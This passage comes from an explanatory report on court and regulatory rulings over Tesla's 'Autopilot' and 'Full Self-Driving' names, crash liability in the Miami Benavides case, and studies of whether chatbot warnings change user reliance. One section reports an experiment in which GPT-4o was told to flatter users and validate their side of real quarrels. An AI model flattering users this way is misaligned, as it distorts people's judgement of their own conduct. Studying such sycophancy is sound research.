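She rejected the cross-country claim as a basis for a class. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, had made it only four times, once at a press conference and three times on Twitter, where one post drew about 300 reactions. A famous person's social media post does not count as something every buyer saw.

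Lin also held that Tesla's disclosures did not cancel the hardware claim. Tesla had told buyers that self-driving depended on "validation and regulatory approval", but a buyer could believe both that the car had the right hardware and that regulators had yet to approve its use. Tesla's manuals described the system as driver assistance, but they covered only what the car could do at present. Lin added that the remark about approval might have led buyers to blame regulators for the delay, when Tesla had not applied to deploy a car at Level 3 or above in California.

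This part of the order shows a problem with Tesla's defence in the DMV case. If "capability" refers to the future, the name is a promise that the car will one day drive itself with its existing equipment. In 2024 Musk told investors that Tesla would have to upgrade the computers in cars with its third version of the hardware if their owners had bought Full Self-Driving. Reading the name as a statement about the future helps Tesla against a regulator who says the car cannot drive itself today, but it gives buyers of older cars a stronger complaint.

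On October 16, 2026, three judges of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, reversed Lin's order. They said there were too many individual questions about what each buyer had seen before paying, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026). Law360's *9th Circ. Decertifies Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' False Ad Classes* likewise attributes the reversal to a lack of proof that every class member saw the same statement on the website. The judges did not decide whether the hardware claim was false, and LoSavio's own suit continues. Law360's *Tesla Drivers Urge Full 9th Circ. To Save False Ad Class* reports that the drivers have since asked the full Ninth Circuit to clarify the standard for such classes.

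A claim about the product's name might have avoided this difficulty. Lin compared Tesla's website to a package label, which courts assume every purchaser sees. The comparison is debatable for a web page that a buyer can skip, but it fits the name very closely, since every buyer bought a product called "Full Self-Driving". However, an earlier order had limited the suit to the two statements about hardware and the cross-country drive.

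The Ninth Circuit's ruling has a larger practical effect than its legal scope suggests. As Lin observed, each buyer lost too little to justify the cost of suing alone. Most buyers were outside the classes anyway, because Tesla's purchase terms sent disputes to private arbitration from May 2017, and Lin's classes covered only people who had bought before then or had opted out of arbitration.

### The Seoul ruling

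The South Korean owners, who had bought their cars with the Full Self-Driving option between 2019 and 2022, brought a contract claim in December 2024 because much of the option had never worked in South Korea (Colliander, 2026, in *Domstol*). On October 29, 2026, the Seoul Central District Court dismissed the case. It held that the option did not promise driving without human intervention and that Tesla had already delivered some of the functions in the package, according to Claims Journal's *South Korean Court Rejects Tesla Owners' Lawsuit Seeking 'Full Self-Driving' Refunds* (2026). The court said that Tesla's duty to deliver the rest depended on technical progress and regulatory approval, that buyers had known this could take a long time, and that Tesla was not responsible for regulatory delays.

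The owners' lawyer, Hwang Yoon Koo, disputes this account of the facts. 凤凰网's *买了FSD却不能用，韩国89名车主起诉特斯拉遭法院驳回* (2026), a Chinese report on the case, quotes him as saying that his clients' cars could not run the package properly without new cameras and other hardware. He also argues that the ruling makes customers bear the consequences when a seller fails to get approval for what it has sold, which he considers contrary to ordinary contract principles. His second argument seems stronger, because a seller usually knows more than its customers about how likely approval is, and Tesla took the money in advance.

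The rulings in Seoul and California on the name "Full Self-Driving" can both be right, though they seem opposed, because the judges were answering different questions. The Korean owners claimed that the name meant Level 5. The Californian judge found only that it would make people think they could stop paying constant attention. A name may be too vague to amount to a promise of Level 5 and still leave a driver less watchful than a Level 2 system requires.

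### Why the regulator won and the buyers did not

| | California DMV | Californian buyers | South Korean owners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint | The names and related advertising | A claim about the cars' hardware | Features that Tesla had not delivered |
| Main obstacle | Showing what a reasonable consumer would believe | Showing that the whole group saw the claim | Showing that Tesla had broken its contract |
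| Remedy sought | Suspension of licences | Money | Refunds |
| Result so far | The DMV won, and Tesla has sued to overturn the decision | No class action, but the suit continues | Dismissed |

A regulator acts for the public, so it doesn't have to link an advertisement to any particular sale. It can simply check whether the advertisement accurately describes the product. Buyers who want their money back must link the advertisement's wording to their own purchases, and buyers suing as a group must do so for every member at once.

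The two kinds of case also treat later information differently, because advertising law gives weight to the first impression, while a court in a contract case looks at everything the parties agreed to, including conditions about future approval. The qualifications that did not excuse Tesla's advertising in California therefore counted as terms of the owners' contracts in Seoul.

The remedy sought also matters. The DMV wanted Tesla to change its wording, which required no estimate of anyone's loss. A refund claim requires valuing the features Tesla delivered, which are seldom worthless. In Seoul, the fact that Tesla had delivered some of the features counted against the owners. Lin noted that most district courts in California subtract the value of what the buyer received.

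Regulators can also put much more pressure on a company than buyers can. The Korean owners asked for at most 9 million won each, or about $590,000 for all 88 of them. A 30-day ban on sales in California would have hurt Tesla far more, and the company removed "Autopilot" from its marketing there within two months. But people who had bought the product under the old names received no money from the DMV's victory. A misleading name can thus be unlawful and still cost the company very little if it drops the name in time.

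### Names in other countries

Germany reached a similar result several years before California. In July 2020 a regional court in Munich ruled for the Wettbewerbszentrale, an industry-funded body that polices unfair competition, and prohibited Tesla from using phrases such as "Autopilot inklusive" in its German advertising. The court reasoned that consumers would expect the car to drive without human help, which was neither technically possible nor legal in Germany. This was a first-instance judgment, and Tesla still sold packages called Autopilot in Europe in early 2026, according to heise.

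In June 2025 France's consumer-protection authority, the DGCCRF, issued an administrative order telling Tesla to stop deceptive practices, including misleading claims about its cars' ability to drive themselves. It gave the company four months to comply and threatened a penalty of €50,000 for each day of delay after that. As in California, the authority could act without first finding a buyer who had lost money.

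China went further and restricted particular words. In April 2025, a few weeks after a fatal crash involving a Xiaomi SU7 that had been running on driver assistance, the industry ministry told carmakers not to use terms such as "autonomous driving" and "smart driving" in advertisements for such systems. The preferred term is "combined driver assistance". Tesla had already dropped "FSD" from the Chinese name of its software. Ten Chinese owners are suing over past sales, seeking refunds and damages of three times the price of the option or of the whole car, according to Claims Journal's report on Seoul.

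Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 combines both methods and makes misleading marketing a crime. One offence bars businesses from using reserved words, symbols or marks to promote a vehicle that the government has not authorised as self-driving. It takes effect only once ministers have listed the reserved terms, a choice that the Ipsos survey was meant to inform. A second offence covers any marketing likely to confuse people into thinking that an unauthorised vehicle can safely and legally drive itself. The government plans to bring the whole Act into force in the second half of 2027.

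A list of reserved words is easy to apply. If "self-driving" is on it, adding "(Supervised)" will probably not help the seller, because the reserved word is still there. But a marketing department can invent a word that is not on the list. A general test covers invented words too, but only after someone has worked out what the public takes them to mean. In California, that took more than three years from the first accusation. Britain uses both, so it can deal quickly with the obvious words and more slowly with the rest.

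The approval process has changed Tesla's European names faster than any of these advertising rules have. Carmakers need official approval before they can offer such a system in Europe, so regulators there can object to a name before the product is on the road. When the Dutch regulator approved a restricted version of the software in April 2026, it said that "a vehicle with FSD Supervised is not self-driving". In early October, while seeking approval in more countries, Tesla began calling the system "Tesla Assisted Driving" on its European websites, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Drops 'Self-Driving' Branding to Appease Europe Regulators* (2026). The Munich Eye's *Tesla renames driving software in Europe amid criticism* reports the same change on the German site, and TechRadar's *Tesla's Full Self-Driving is dead in the UK and Europe* reports it for Britain too. By late October eight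 EU countries had approved the system, according to Colliander, but Sweden did not expect to allow general use before the spring or summer of 2027.

Tesla kept "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" on its American site. Similar technology now has names that give quite different impressions on the two continents, but drivers on both must watch the road throughout.

### Whether "(Supervised)" corrects the name

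The best argument for the qualifier is that it appears wherever Tesla writes the name in full. It also addresses the need for a driver's attention, the point on which the judge found the old name misleading. The DMV was satisfied with it.

The judge ruled on "Full Self-Driving Capability", and the DMV then decided not to act against the newer name. That enforcement decision does not prevent a court from finding the newer name misleading in a private lawsuit or under another country's law. The Dutch regulator allowed the system on the road but still thought it necessary to publicly contradict the name.

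Whether "(Supervised)" can work as a qualifier depends on what "self-driving" means. A qualifier normally narrows the word it accompanies. Decaffeinated coffee, for example, is still coffee. But if "self-driving" has the strict meaning that Smith documented, in which the user need not pay attention, then a system that needs constant supervision is not self-driving. "(Supervised)" then contradicts the rest of the name, and readers have to decide which part of the name to believe.

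The word "Supervised" also leaves unclear who must watch the car and how closely. A buyer who has heard of robotaxis with remote operators might suppose that Tesla does some of the watching. A supervisor at work may look in only now and then, but a Level 2 driver must be ready to brake at any moment.

In the Ipsos results, fewer people thought they could let go of the wheel under the qualified name than under "Autopilot", so the DMV had some reason to act only against "Autopilot". But most respondents still did not realise that a system with the qualified name requires full attention, so a regulator who applied the Californian judge's test could find that name misleading too.

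A qualifier that Tesla added under pressure from a regulator can also help the company in crash cases, as evidence of what the driver knew. The driver's lawyer can reply that Tesla kept selling the car as fully self-driving after an official finding that similar words were misleading. The name "Tesla Assisted Driving" would be equally good evidence for Tesla and would make that reply much harder, because "assisted" already implies that a human is driving.

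## How crash cases divide fault between driver and maker

In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami assigned 67% of the blame for a fatal crash to the driver, George McGee, and 33% to Tesla. McGee had switched on his car's Autopilot and looked away from the road. Tesla argued that he was the sole cause, and it could point to a long series of warnings and to his own admission that watching the road was his job. The jury still ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million.

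### The crash on Card Sound Road

The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) sets out the facts of *Benavides v. Tesla*, most of them undisputed. On April 25, 2019, McGee was driving a 2019 Model S on a mostly unlit two-lane road in Key Largo, Florida. Autopilot's cruise control was limited to 45 mph on such roads, but McGee overrode it by pressing the accelerator and took the car to 62 mph with the automatic steering still on. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, pushing it into two people. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was badly hurt.

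McGee told the emergency operator, "Oh my God, I wasn't looking." He later agreed that he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, or about 11 seconds at his speed. He also said he had known that Autopilot did not make the car self-driving and would not stop at stop signs.

The driver had thought of Autopilot as a "copilot" that would keep him in his lane and avoid crashes, and he expected it to stop for a parked car. Judge Beth Bloom compared him to a ship's captain who accepts responsibility for the voyage but believes the first mate can take over. The volunteers who drove the "AutonoDrive" Cadillac held a similar mix of beliefs.

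### How the name reached the jury

The victims' side made four claims, and Bloom dismissed two before trial. The manufacturing-defect claim failed because nothing suggested that McGee's car differed from Tesla's design. The negligent-misrepresentation claim failed because Florida law requires the injured person to have relied on the false statement, and neither of the two people beside the Tahoe had relied on anything Tesla said.

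That left design defect and failure to warn, and the name "Autopilot" mattered to both. A Florida jury can apply the consumer-expectation test, or ask whether leaving out a reasonable alternative design made the product unreasonably dangerous. The consumer-expectation test allows evidence about what a product's name and the company's publicity lead people to expect. Bloom therefore let the jury hear Elon Musk's statements about Autopilot, but excluded those that were only about future self-driving cars. In the years before the crash, Musk had said that cars on Autopilot were already safer than human drivers, and that Autopilot could have saved about half a million people if everyone had had it.

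There was no evidence that McGee had heard any of this, and he did not think Musk had influenced his purchase. In the Californian class action, the buyers lost because it was unclear who had seen Tesla's claims. McGee's lack of exposure to the claims mattered much less in Miami because the consumer-expectation test concerns an ordinary buyer, not one particular driver. It did matter for punitive damages, which punish a defendant instead of compensating a victim. According to Tesla's post-trial motion (2025), the company persuaded Bloom that the jury could not use Musk's statements to decide on punishment, since McGee never heard them and they had not caused the crash.

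The name also helped the failure-to-warn claim survive. A maker has no duty to warn of an obvious danger, and Tesla said the danger of not watching the road could not be more obvious. Bloom thought the real issue was whether the danger of relying on Autopilot to avoid a collision was obvious. She wrote that reasonable people might disagree about that, because the name arguably implied that the car could do more than it could.

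The evidence that the name misled drivers was fairly thin. Mary Cummings, an expert for the victims' side, admitted that she had no study or data showing that it confused users. The federal car-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), had called the term misleading because it suggests that drivers are not in control. In a German survey commissioned by Tesla, only 47 of 675 drivers (7%) thought the car could drive itself, though Bloom called this a significant number.

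### Why the warnings were not enough

Tesla had warned McGee many times. In the owner's manual, Tesla told drivers to use the automatic steering only on highways and limited-access roads, and with full attention. McGee had to accept the feature's limits before first using it, and the car displayed a reminder each time he switched it on. Tesla says the car gave him one audible alert to hold the wheel and four visual warnings in the last 75 seconds before the crash.

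Even so, Bloom would not rule before trial that the warnings were adequate. The messages on the screen told drivers to pay attention without mentioning injury or death, which made them instructions rather than warnings under Florida law. The manual did mention death, and its wording appeared clear to her, but McGee had never read it. Normally that would defeat a failure-to-warn claim, since better wording would not have helped a driver who never read it. Florida law makes an exception if the maker is to blame for the warning going unread, and the victims' side argued that Tesla had hidden the manual in a touchscreen. Tesla answered that McGee had not read the printed manuals for his other cars either. That is a good answer, and the failure-to-warn claim was probably the weaker of the two.

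The design claim did not depend on whether McGee had read anything. The victims' experts said that Autopilot had three main faults:

- It worked on roads for which Tesla said it was unsuitable. Cadillac already used geofencing, a digital map limit, to confine Super Cruise to approved roads.
- It checked for hands on the wheel and not for eyes on the road.
- It failed to brake or sound an alarm for the junction and the Tahoe, although the car's computer had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, the Tahoe and a pedestrian.

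A perfectly worded manual would have left all three in place. A maker has to allow for foreseeable carelessness, which includes ignoring a warning. A warning can therefore defeat the claim that the maker failed to disclose a danger without defeating the claim that it should have removed the danger. In the Texas case of the exploding tyre, the injured man had ignored the warning, but the maker still lost because a safer design existed.

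Tesla's warnings gave its opponents evidence. In the three months he had owned the car, McGee had 23 "strikeouts", in which Autopilot shut itself off because he was inattentive. He often pulled over, shifted into park and back into drive, and carried on with Autopilot. He had already had one strikeout on the trip that ended in the crash. Tesla took this as proof that he was reckless and had ignored everything he was told. But it also showed that Tesla's system had recorded him ignoring the warnings and kept letting him turn Autopilot back on. A lockout works even on a driver who doesn't read messages, and Alan Moore, the other main expert for the victims' side, said that Tesla should have disabled the automatic steering for a week after three forced shutdowns.

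Tesla's strongest reply was about what was possible in 2019, because Florida juries must judge a design by the technology of its time. According to Tesla, more than 70 models then had driver assistance, but only the Cadillac had geofencing, and only four cars watched the driver with a camera. Tesla also found in tests that none of the top-rated cars could have avoided the crash at McGee's speed. The detections came from a "shadow mode" that collected data for future features and had no control over the brakes.

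This argument is persuasive about the braking, especially as McGee had his foot on the accelerator, but less so about the other two faults. If one manufacturer had geofencing and four cars had cameras, Tesla could have used them too. Tesla says geofencing suited a hands-free system built around maps, not Tesla's own system.

It is harder to say whether either feature would have saved Benavides Leon. The victims' experts conceded that McGee might have reached for his phone in an ordinary car, and that drivers without Autopilot also run that stop sign. But they thought he would probably have paid more attention if Autopilot had not made him complacent. Bloom held that this testimony was enough for a jury to consider. The verdict does not show which theory the jury accepted, so Tesla argues that it needs a new trial if even one theory fails.

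### What 33% came to

The jury first valued the victims' losses without regard to fault. It then divided the fault, and the court multiplied each loss by Tesla's percentage.

| | Loss found by the jury | Tesla's 33% |
|---|---|---|
| Dillon Angulo | $70 million | $23.10 million |
| Benavides Leon's family, first award | $35 million | $11.55 million |
| Benavides Leon's family, second award | $24 million | $7.92 million |
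| Total | $129 million | $42.57 million |

The jury added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone, for a final sum of $242.57 million. Tesla had turned down a $60 million settlement offer, according to Fortune (2025).

McGee's 67% share comes to $86.43 million. Reuters' *Florida jury orders Tesla to pay $243m in 2019 autopilot crash* (2025) explains that he was not a defendant and will not pay it, though he had earlier settled separately with the victims. Florida does not make one wrongdoer cover another's share in a case like this, so the victims bear whatever McGee's settlement did not cover. When a label helps shift fault onto a driver, the people he hits may therefore bear the loss, even though they never saw the label.

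Punitive damages considerably change the maker's incentives. They raise Tesla's payment from a third of the harm to 188% of it. If Tesla paid only a third, it would leave the rest out of its calculations about safety. The appeal will therefore affect Tesla's incentive to make its cars safer, as well as the amount it owes in this case.

### The appeal

In February 2026, Judge Bloom refused to overturn the verdict against Tesla, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026). Tesla had complained that Musk's statements misled the jury, but she found no new arguments in its motion (Electrek, 2026). Tesla then appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. The appeal was pending as of July 9, according to the latest update from the U.S. Chamber of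 Commerce (2026).

Electrek reports that on the same day, the attorneys general of those three states asked the court to throw out the judgment or at least cut the punitive damages. Florida caps punitive damages at three times the compensatory damages "awarded". The victims' side applies the multiple to all $129 million in compensatory damages, which would permit up to $387 million, while Tesla applies it only to its own $42.57 million share. Fortune (2025) describes the same disagreement, but over a pretrial agreement between the two sides. Tesla also argues that in this case the US Constitution bars punitive damages larger than the compensatory damages, and that Florida law allows none.

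| If the appeals court decides that | Punitive damages | Tesla pays in total |
|---|---|---|
| The jury's award stands | $200 million | $242.57 million |
| The cap is three times Tesla's share | $127.71 million | $170.28 million |
| The Constitution allows one to one | $42.57 million | $85.14 million |
| Florida law allows no punishment | $0 | $42.57 million |

Tesla's reading of the cap on punitive damages would make shifting fault to the driver more valuable to carmakers. If the full award stands, each percentage point of fault that moves from Tesla to McGee saves Tesla $1.29 million. Under Tesla's reading, each point also lowers the maximum punitive award by $3.87 million, for a total saving of $5.16 million. Persuading a jury to assign the driver ten more points, perhaps with a supervision qualifier as evidence, would then save Tesla $51.6 million instead of $12.9 million.

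Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that there is no legal basis for punishing Tesla when the jury held the driver primarily responsible. That does not quite follow, because the jury's fault percentages compare two parties, while punitive damages depend on how badly one of them behaved. According to the law firm Hanson Bridgett (2025), the jury had to decide whether Tesla had shown "conscious disregard or indifference" to life and safety. A company could meet that standard and still be less to blame than a driver who was not watching the road.

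Tesla has a better argument based on *Tesla v. Banner*. In that case, a Florida appeals court ruled in 2025 that the family of a man killed in a 2018 Model 3 could not seek punitive damages. The court relied partly on Tesla's repeated warnings against misuse and partly on Autopilot's compliance with industry standards. Before trial, Bloom had found *Banner* different because its record did not seem to show that Tesla knew of the danger and could have fixed it. Tesla says the evidence in the two cases was essentially the same. If the Eleventh Circuit agrees, Tesla's warnings could save it $200 million in punitive damages, even though they did not defeat the design claim.

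### The trials Tesla won

Tesla won two jury trials in California in 2023. In April, a Los Angeles jury awarded nothing to Justine Hsu, whose Model S had swerved into a median on a city street while on Autopilot. Tesla pointed out that it had told drivers in the manual not to use the feature on city streets. Jurors told reporters afterwards that driver distraction was to blame and that Tesla had clearly warned that the car did not drive itself.

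In Miami, the plaintiffs used the same kind of warning against Tesla, asking why the car let drivers use Autopilot on roads where the manual told them not to. Hsu was both plaintiff and driver, so she had received the warnings herself, but Benavides Leon and Angulo had received none and had done nothing Tesla could blame them for.

The second case, *Molander v. Tesla*, was about a Model 3 that left a highway east of Los Angeles in 2019 and hit a tree, killing its owner, Micah Lee, and seriously injuring two passengers. Tesla said that Lee had been drinking and that it was unclear whether Autopilot was on. In October 2023, on the fourth day of deliberations, the jury found no manufacturing defect by a vote of 9 to 3. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects Following 70-Page Summary Judgment*, which describes the case without naming it, says the jury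 "had no trouble" clearing Tesla, but the divided vote and the length of the deliberations suggest otherwise.

*Molander* provides little evidence about whether Autopilot makes drivers complacent, because the jury ruled on a manufacturing defect, the kind of claim that Bloom dismissed in Miami. The later jury also had more evidence, since NHTSA criticized how Autopilot kept drivers attentive, and Tesla issued a recall in response, after the two Californian verdicts.

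Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) suggests that Tesla's strategy of blaming the driver may no longer work with juries, but it is early to say so. The Miami jury mostly accepted that argument, putting two-thirds of the fault on the driver, McGee, and three trials with different facts cannot establish a trend.

Settlements make the pattern harder to see, because they don't assign percentages of fault and because a company is likely to settle the cases it most expects to lose. In April 2024, just before trial, Tesla settled with the family of Walter Huang, an Apple engineer who died when his Model X hit a highway barrier on Autopilot. In September 2025, weeks after the Miami verdict, Tesla settled with the family of Jovani Maldonado, a 15-year-old killed when a Tesla on Autopilot hit his father's vehicle.

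### When prosecutors charge the driver

In criminal cases over such crashes, prosecutors have so far charged the driver. In December 2019, Kevin Aziz Riad's Tesla Model S was on Autopilot when it left a freeway in Gardena, California, ran a red light at 74 mph and hit a Honda Civic, killing both people in the Civic. Prosecutors charged Riad with two counts of vehicular manslaughter but did not charge Tesla. He pleaded no contest and received two years' probation in 2023.

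Rafaela Vasquez was the safety driver in the Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018. A year later, prosecutors announced they had found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. In 2020 they charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. Federal crash investigators had named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause, but they also faulted Uber for poor safety assessment and doing too little to supervise its operators or prevent complacency. Uber had earlier reduced the crew of its test cars from two people to one.

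Vasquez's case comes closest to Elish's moral crumple zone. Uber designed both the system and her job, but only she was convicted. The company did settle with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks of the crash. Riad's case is less clear because he chose where to use Autopilot and could have braked.

McGee fits the idea badly because he had considerable control over the car. His foot was on the accelerator, and he would have had a clear view for 11 seconds if he had looked up. Moore accepted that in the last five seconds McGee was better placed than Tesla to prevent the crash. McGee deserved most of the blame he received. The verdict is also evidence against the idea that a human at the wheel will shield the maker from blame, although Tesla wanted the jury to see McGee that way. In its post-trial motion, Tesla still called the crash "entirely the doing of a driver who was reckless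 in the extreme".

Procedure explains part of the difference between the civil and criminal results. A civil jury can divide fault into percentages, but a criminal court has to decide whether the driver is guilty. The maker's share of the blame is no defence unless it breaks the chain of causation or raises doubt about the driver's own negligence. It is also much easier to prove what one driver did in a few seconds than what a company knew over several years. Florida's highest court has compared the conduct needed for punitive damages against a carmaker to manslaughter. The Miami jury awarded punitive damages against Tesla, but on a lower standard of proof than a criminal conviction requires.

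## Whether chatbot warnings change what users do

The notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info" gives readers much the same job that the label "(Supervised)" gives drivers, watching the system and catching its errors. Readers usually have more time than drivers, so the notice should be more likely to work, but experiments have found only mixed evidence that general notices like this do. Cues that mark a specific answer as doubtful look more promising, though researchers have tested them less.

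### The steps between a warning and a better decision

For a warning to prevent a mistake, the user has to doubt the answer, check it, find the error and act on the finding. People can fail at any of these steps, so Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) separate them in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, a review centred on chatbots that organisations offer to customers, patients or staff. A user may doubt an answer and follow it anyway, or look it up and still miss the error. Some people reject an answer without checking it, so they avoid bad advice but also miss good advice.

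In an invented example, a chatbot gives 100 wrong answers. Users doubt 50 of them, check half of those, and find the error in 60% of their checks, so they catch 15 errors. If a warning makes them doubt 60 answers and changes nothing else, they catch 18. If instead a link to the source leads them to check 80% of the original 50, they catch 24. A general notice mainly affects whether users doubt an answer, and much of its effect is lost because they don't check the answer or don't find the error.

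Researchers rarely measure doubt, checking and reliance separately. All 18 studies in the review's table examined whether people relied on the answer, but only six also examined whether they checked it, and two others examined whether they doubted it. When a warning fails, researchers therefore usually can't tell at which step it failed. In one study that recorded the process, 77 people received chatbot replies containing planted false information. Those who relied on the replies most tended to copy whole paragraphs, and they sometimes hesitated over a falsehood because they doubted it but accepted it anyway.

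Blanchard and colleagues conclude that general warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures they reviewed. Such warnings are also among the easiest measures for an organisation to adopt. Few of the studies observed an organisation's own chatbot in real use, so the conclusion about their effects rests mostly on quizzes, simulated advice and similar tasks.

### Warnings that changed little

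The most direct test of the ChatGPT notice found no effect. Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, gave 186 fourth-year medical students three short cases, each written to fit two diagnoses. The students chose one diagnosis, read an explanation, attributed to ChatGPT, of why the other was correct, and could then switch. A randomly chosen group saw the notice prominently with the explanation. Students switched 15.3% of the time without the notice and 15.9% with it.

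The paper's title is more definite than its data justify. The odds ratio was 1.09, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.46 to 2.59. Starting from a switching rate of 15.3%, that interval covers rates from roughly 8% to 32%, so the notice could have halved the students' willingness to switch or doubled it. Students in both groups also gave ChatGPT's advice little weight, averaging 0.15 on a scale where 1 means adopting the advice completely. That is half the average in earlier experiments on advice, and it left the notice little room to make them more cautious.

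Each case fitted both diagnoses, so a student who switched had not necessarily made a mistake. The trial therefore shows how willing students were to take advice, but not whether the notice helped them reject bad advice. There is weak evidence that the notice made students think. Among students who kept their diagnosis, 60% of those who saw the notice explained why they disagreed with ChatGPT, compared with 51% of those who did not see it (*p* = 0.059).

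A much larger experiment dealt with sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to flatter users and agree with them even when they are wrong. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, analysed 2,610 people who each discussed a real quarrel from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o, a model from 2024. The researchers had instructed it to treat the user's behaviour as reasonable and justified. One group saw no banner above the chat, and the others saw one of three throughout:

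- "This chatbot is AI, not human."
- A warning that the chatbot may agree with users and validate them even when they are wrong.
- The same warning, with a statement that this has been shown to harm people's relationships and well-being.

The plain AI banner had no detectable effect on any of the outcomes measured. Both sycophancy warnings lowered people's trust in the chatbot, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations depending on the measure, and made them less likely to say they would use it again. But people who saw these warnings were still about as sure that they had been in the right, and were no more willing to apologise or make amends.

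The longest warning had similar estimated effects on opinion and judgement. It lowered the chatbot's perceived objectivity by 0.11 standard deviations, which was statistically significant, and people's belief that they were right by 0.09, which was not. Ibrahim and colleagues had decided beforehand that an effect of 0.15 would be large enough to matter. The confidence interval for belief in being right extended to a reduction of 0.20, so the warning may have had a modest benefit on that measure. The evidence against a meaningful benefit is stronger for making amends, where the interval for the longest warning excluded any improvement above 0.09.

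One explanation the researchers offer is that a label changes people's considered opinion of a chatbot, while flattery works by making them feel understood, a feeling that none of the banners reduced. People may also accept that flattery influences others but doubt that it influences them. The result may not carry over to factual errors, because the conversations were about quarrels. The warning could raise doubt about the chatbot's answer, but users had no obvious way to check who was right.

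In an experiment that Blanchard and colleagues review, material that discredited AI as a source made people more sceptical of AI in general but did not reduce the influence of specific AI-generated falsehoods. In medical scenarios, *But it sounded confident* found only a modest and inconsistent link between disclaimers and people's stated willingness to seek a second opinion.

Some users see little new information in a disclaimer. In *Mitigating Patient and Consumer Safety Risks When Using Conversational Assistants*, an older experiment with voice assistants, one participant said the medical disclaimer was "stating the obvious", and another summed it up as "Cover Yourself". A user who thinks a notice is meant to protect the company has less reason to treat it as advice about the answer.

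### Warnings that helped on some tasks

A one-sentence reminder helped in one experiment with 400 people. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, asked them to answer logic questions from the American law school admission test and to estimate how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in a jar. Participants answered alone, then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. The researchers made good and bad advice about equally common. For one group, each piece of advice ended with a reminder to verify it because the chatbot might not know the full context.

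The aim was appropriate reliance, which means following the system when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Bo and colleagues measured this by dividing the share of good advice people followed by the share of bad advice they followed. A ratio of 1 means people followed good and bad advice equally often. For the jar task, the figures below count advice as followed if the person moved their answer more than halfway towards it.

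| Task | Good advice followed | Bad advice followed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic, no reminder | 66% | 56% | 1.17 |
| Logic, with reminder | 71% | 44% | 1.62 |
| Jar, no reminder | 80% | 61% | 1.32 |
| Jar, with reminder | 74% | 53% | 1.38 |

On the logic questions, the reminder seems to have helped people tell good advice from bad. On the jar task, people followed both good and bad advice somewhat less, and the ratio between the two barely changed. The logic result was significant (*p* = 0.04), but it was one of 36 comparisons, and the researchers did not correct for multiple comparisons. Chance alone would produce about two such results. The reminder also did not significantly change how many logic questions people finally got right.

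The setting was favourable in that everyone had to think about the question before seeing the advice, which many chatbot users do not do. But the researchers had asked participants not to consult outside sources, so "verify" could only mean thinking again. Bo and colleagues also warn of alarm fatigue, in which people learn to ignore a warning that is usually unfounded, but their participants finished in about ten minutes, too soon for that to develop. The Volvo drivers in the IIHS study became less attentive over a month.

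*Disclosures & Disclaimers*, by Bo, Kumar and colleagues, reports similar, tentative evidence from a classroom experiment with 199 students in a Canadian database course in spring 2024. The students could use a tutor built on GPT-4 for an assignment that counted towards their grade. For some of them, the tutor ended its replies with a caution about its accuracy. On the first question, which the tutor handled badly, students who revised their answers with its help lost marks on average. Those who saw the cautions lost 0.05 of a mark out of 1, compared with 0.14 for the rest, a difference that just missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.06).

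Students who saw the cautions also wrote longer messages to the tutor, averaging 26 words instead of 22, perhaps because they were explaining or questioning more. None of them mentioned the cautions in their comments. Students wanted a more reliable tutor or an easier way to check it. A disclaimer makes the user responsible for mistakes, but one student asked for a guarantee that "any mistakes are on [LLM Tutor] and not on me".

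The best results for a warning come from a simulated diagnostic system rather than a chatbot, and they did not fully hold up. In three experiments reported in *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026), participants diagnosed an invented disease by judging whether a tissue image had more dark or light cells. An "AI" labelled each image and was always wrong about one type, in which the amounts of the two colours were fairly close. After 60 images, the researchers switched the AI off and participants continued alone. The table gives the percentage of errors on the type of image that the AI got wrong.

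| Warning tested | AI on, no warning | AI on, warning | AI off, no warning | AI off, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "20% of the recommendations made by the AI are wrong" | 29 | 13 | 19 | 7 |
| General statement that AI can be biased and make errors | 30 | 17 | 28 | 14 |
| The same general statement, repeated with new participants | 35 | 32 | 24 | 15 |

People told that 80% of the recommendations were correct, which is equivalent to saying that 20% were wrong, had a 20% error rate while the AI was on. This was not significantly different from the error rate of the group given no figure. Advertising a system's accuracy may therefore make users less careful than publishing its error rate, although the experiment did not find a significant difference between the two wordings.

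The general statement worked well in the second experiment. In the third, it had almost no effect while participants had the AI's help, but Vicente and Matute argue that it still reduced how far people carried the AI's bias into their later, unassisted decisions. Their evidence is that, at that stage, unwarned participants differed significantly from people who had never had the AI's help, while warned participants did not. But the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly from each other, so the evidence for the claim is weaker than the figures of 15% and 24% suggest.

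The third experiment also shows how much wrong advice can reduce accuracy on an easy task. Assisted participants misjudged about a third of the images on which they received it, while people working without the AI misjudged only 4% of the same images. Most assisted participants, warned or not, said afterwards that they had noticed errors in the AI's recommendations, and their average guess at its error rate was close to the truth. Many still followed its advice, even though they could check each answer by looking at the image.

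### Cues about a particular answer

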